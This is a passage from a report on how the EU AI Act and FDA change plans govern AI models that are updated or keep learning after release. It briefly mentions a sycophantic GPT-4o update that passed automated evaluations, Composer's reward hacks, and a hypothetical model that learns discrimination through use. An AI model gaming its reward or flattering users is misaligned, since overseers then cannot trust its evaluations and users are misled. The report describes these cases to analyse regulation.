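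Even a planned update can cause problems in other systems that rely on the updated one. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system uses this score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward alarms. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the other two systems were tested. The ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

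This case is hypothetical, but approving plans one product at a time does have this limitation. In its guidance, the FDA partly addresses it by asking manufacturers whether they need to test an updated device together with the equipment around it.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition of substantial modification, so that providers are not discouraged from improving their systems. Because many small updates could then add up to a large change, it suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has together become substantial. Such a check would partly serve as an anchored bound, provided that it compared the current system with the one in the original assessment. Its frequency would also matter, because at Composer's maximum rate there would be about 1,750 updates between annual checks.

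### General-purpose models have no assessed baseline

Most of the models in the earlier sections, including Composer and GPT-4o, can do many things, but that alone does not make them high-risk systems under the Act. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the postponement did not affect these duties. Providers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also evaluate it and assess and reduce the risks. These duties continue after release, but none of them requires providers to get new approval before updating a model.

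A plan approved in advance would be hard to write for such a model. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems lack a first conformity assessment with a defined purpose, so there is nothing to compare a modified version with. The patient monitor has one task and two numbers that measure its performance, but no one could test a change such as "improve at whatever programmers ask for" in the FDA's sense. A developer could instead write a plan for the behaviour that must not change, such as refusing to help with attacks, and set pass marks for it.

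A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become its provider. CERRE describes the test for this as whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. The test fits deliberate fine-tuning better than learning in use, where a customer may change a model a great deal without deciding to.

The Act is also unclear about live experiments. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, which requires a plan, registration and informed consent, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain when an A/B test of an updated model counts as research and when it counts as a release. A live learning loop like Cursor's has no clear boundary between the two.

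### Who answers for a model that its users changed

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product and will fit learning models badly. For instance, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate if models gain abilities in use. If each user's copy learns separately, there may also be at least as many models as users.

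A column in Mint by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal makes a similar point using an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model with one billion weights could not solve any of a set of puzzles at first, but solved over 70% of them after training on notes it wrote for itself. The experiment shows that a small model can improve greatly at a narrow task, but it does not show that such a model could acquire dangerous abilities unnoticed.

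Wilf-Townsend also doubts that regulators could solve the problem by supervising companies instead of models, because supervising a developer's practices works best when the important decisions happen before release. In his example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent had little means of noticing or preventing the change, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer had control.

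The Mint column proposes dividing liability in such cases as it is divided for electricity, where the power company is liable up to the meter and the household is liable for the wiring and appliances beyond it. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once developers had done so, deployers would be strictly liable for any harm, even if they had taken precautions.

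That would give deployers a strong reason to be careful, and perhaps to demand evidence from developers. But the rule depends on safeguards that nobody has yet shown how to build. The analogy also fails when the developer runs the updates. Cursor's users supplied the reactions, but Cursor chose the reward, the settings and the release time, and gave everyone the resulting model. No individual customer could have been responsible for that model the way a household is responsible for its wiring. Wilf-Townsend's worry about lost control is most serious when customers run and train their own copies.

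His own suggestions are more tentative. He thinks someone who deliberately trains a model to break the law should bear some responsibility. Regulators might monitor models continuously or examine individual copies, though this would reduce users' privacy. They might also regulate "upstream", by setting rules for how developers allow their models to change. Change plans do roughly this, and they do not depend on a model staying fixed, so they answer part of his objection, though so far only for products with a narrow purpose. He also acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive, or may prove harmless.

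### Results, procedure or settings

The two regimes ask developers to commit to different things.

| | FDA change plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Pass marks for each change, compared with the original and the last version | Continued compliance, with performance changes determined in advance |
| Procedure | Methods for data, retraining, testing and release | Technical means of staying compliant; no fixed list of methods |
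| Settings | Planned changes to hyperparameters, with reasons; no required values | No specific requirement |
| Amount of change | Expected update frequency; suggested guardrails for automatic updates | No numerical limit |
| Change outside the plan | Usually a new submission | A new conformity assessment if the change is substantial |

The FDA's plan is mainly a commitment to results and procedure, but it can also cover training settings as part of the retraining method. The FDA's examples of what a manufacturer might plan to change include hyperparameters, loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces) and the set of weights open to retraining. A manufacturer that wrote a fixed learning rate into its protocol and later raised it would depart from the plan, and would probably need a new submission even if the new model passed every test. The commitment would be legally binding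 without any cryptography. Outsiders might never see the rate, since manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public summary, and the FDA would depend on the company's own records to discover the change.

The EU rule focuses more on results than the US rule does. This leaves providers free to choose better training methods, but it protects only the qualities that someone thought to measure. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on the company's automated evaluations, so a plan based on those evaluations would have allowed it.

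Committing to a learning procedure in advance can also delay repairs to it, because its faults often appear only in use. Cursor repaired Composer's reward hacks by changing the reward and the rule for discarding data. Under an FDA-style plan that committed it to the original reward and rule, Cursor could have stopped updating at once, but would probably have needed a new authorisation before resuming with the repaired procedure.
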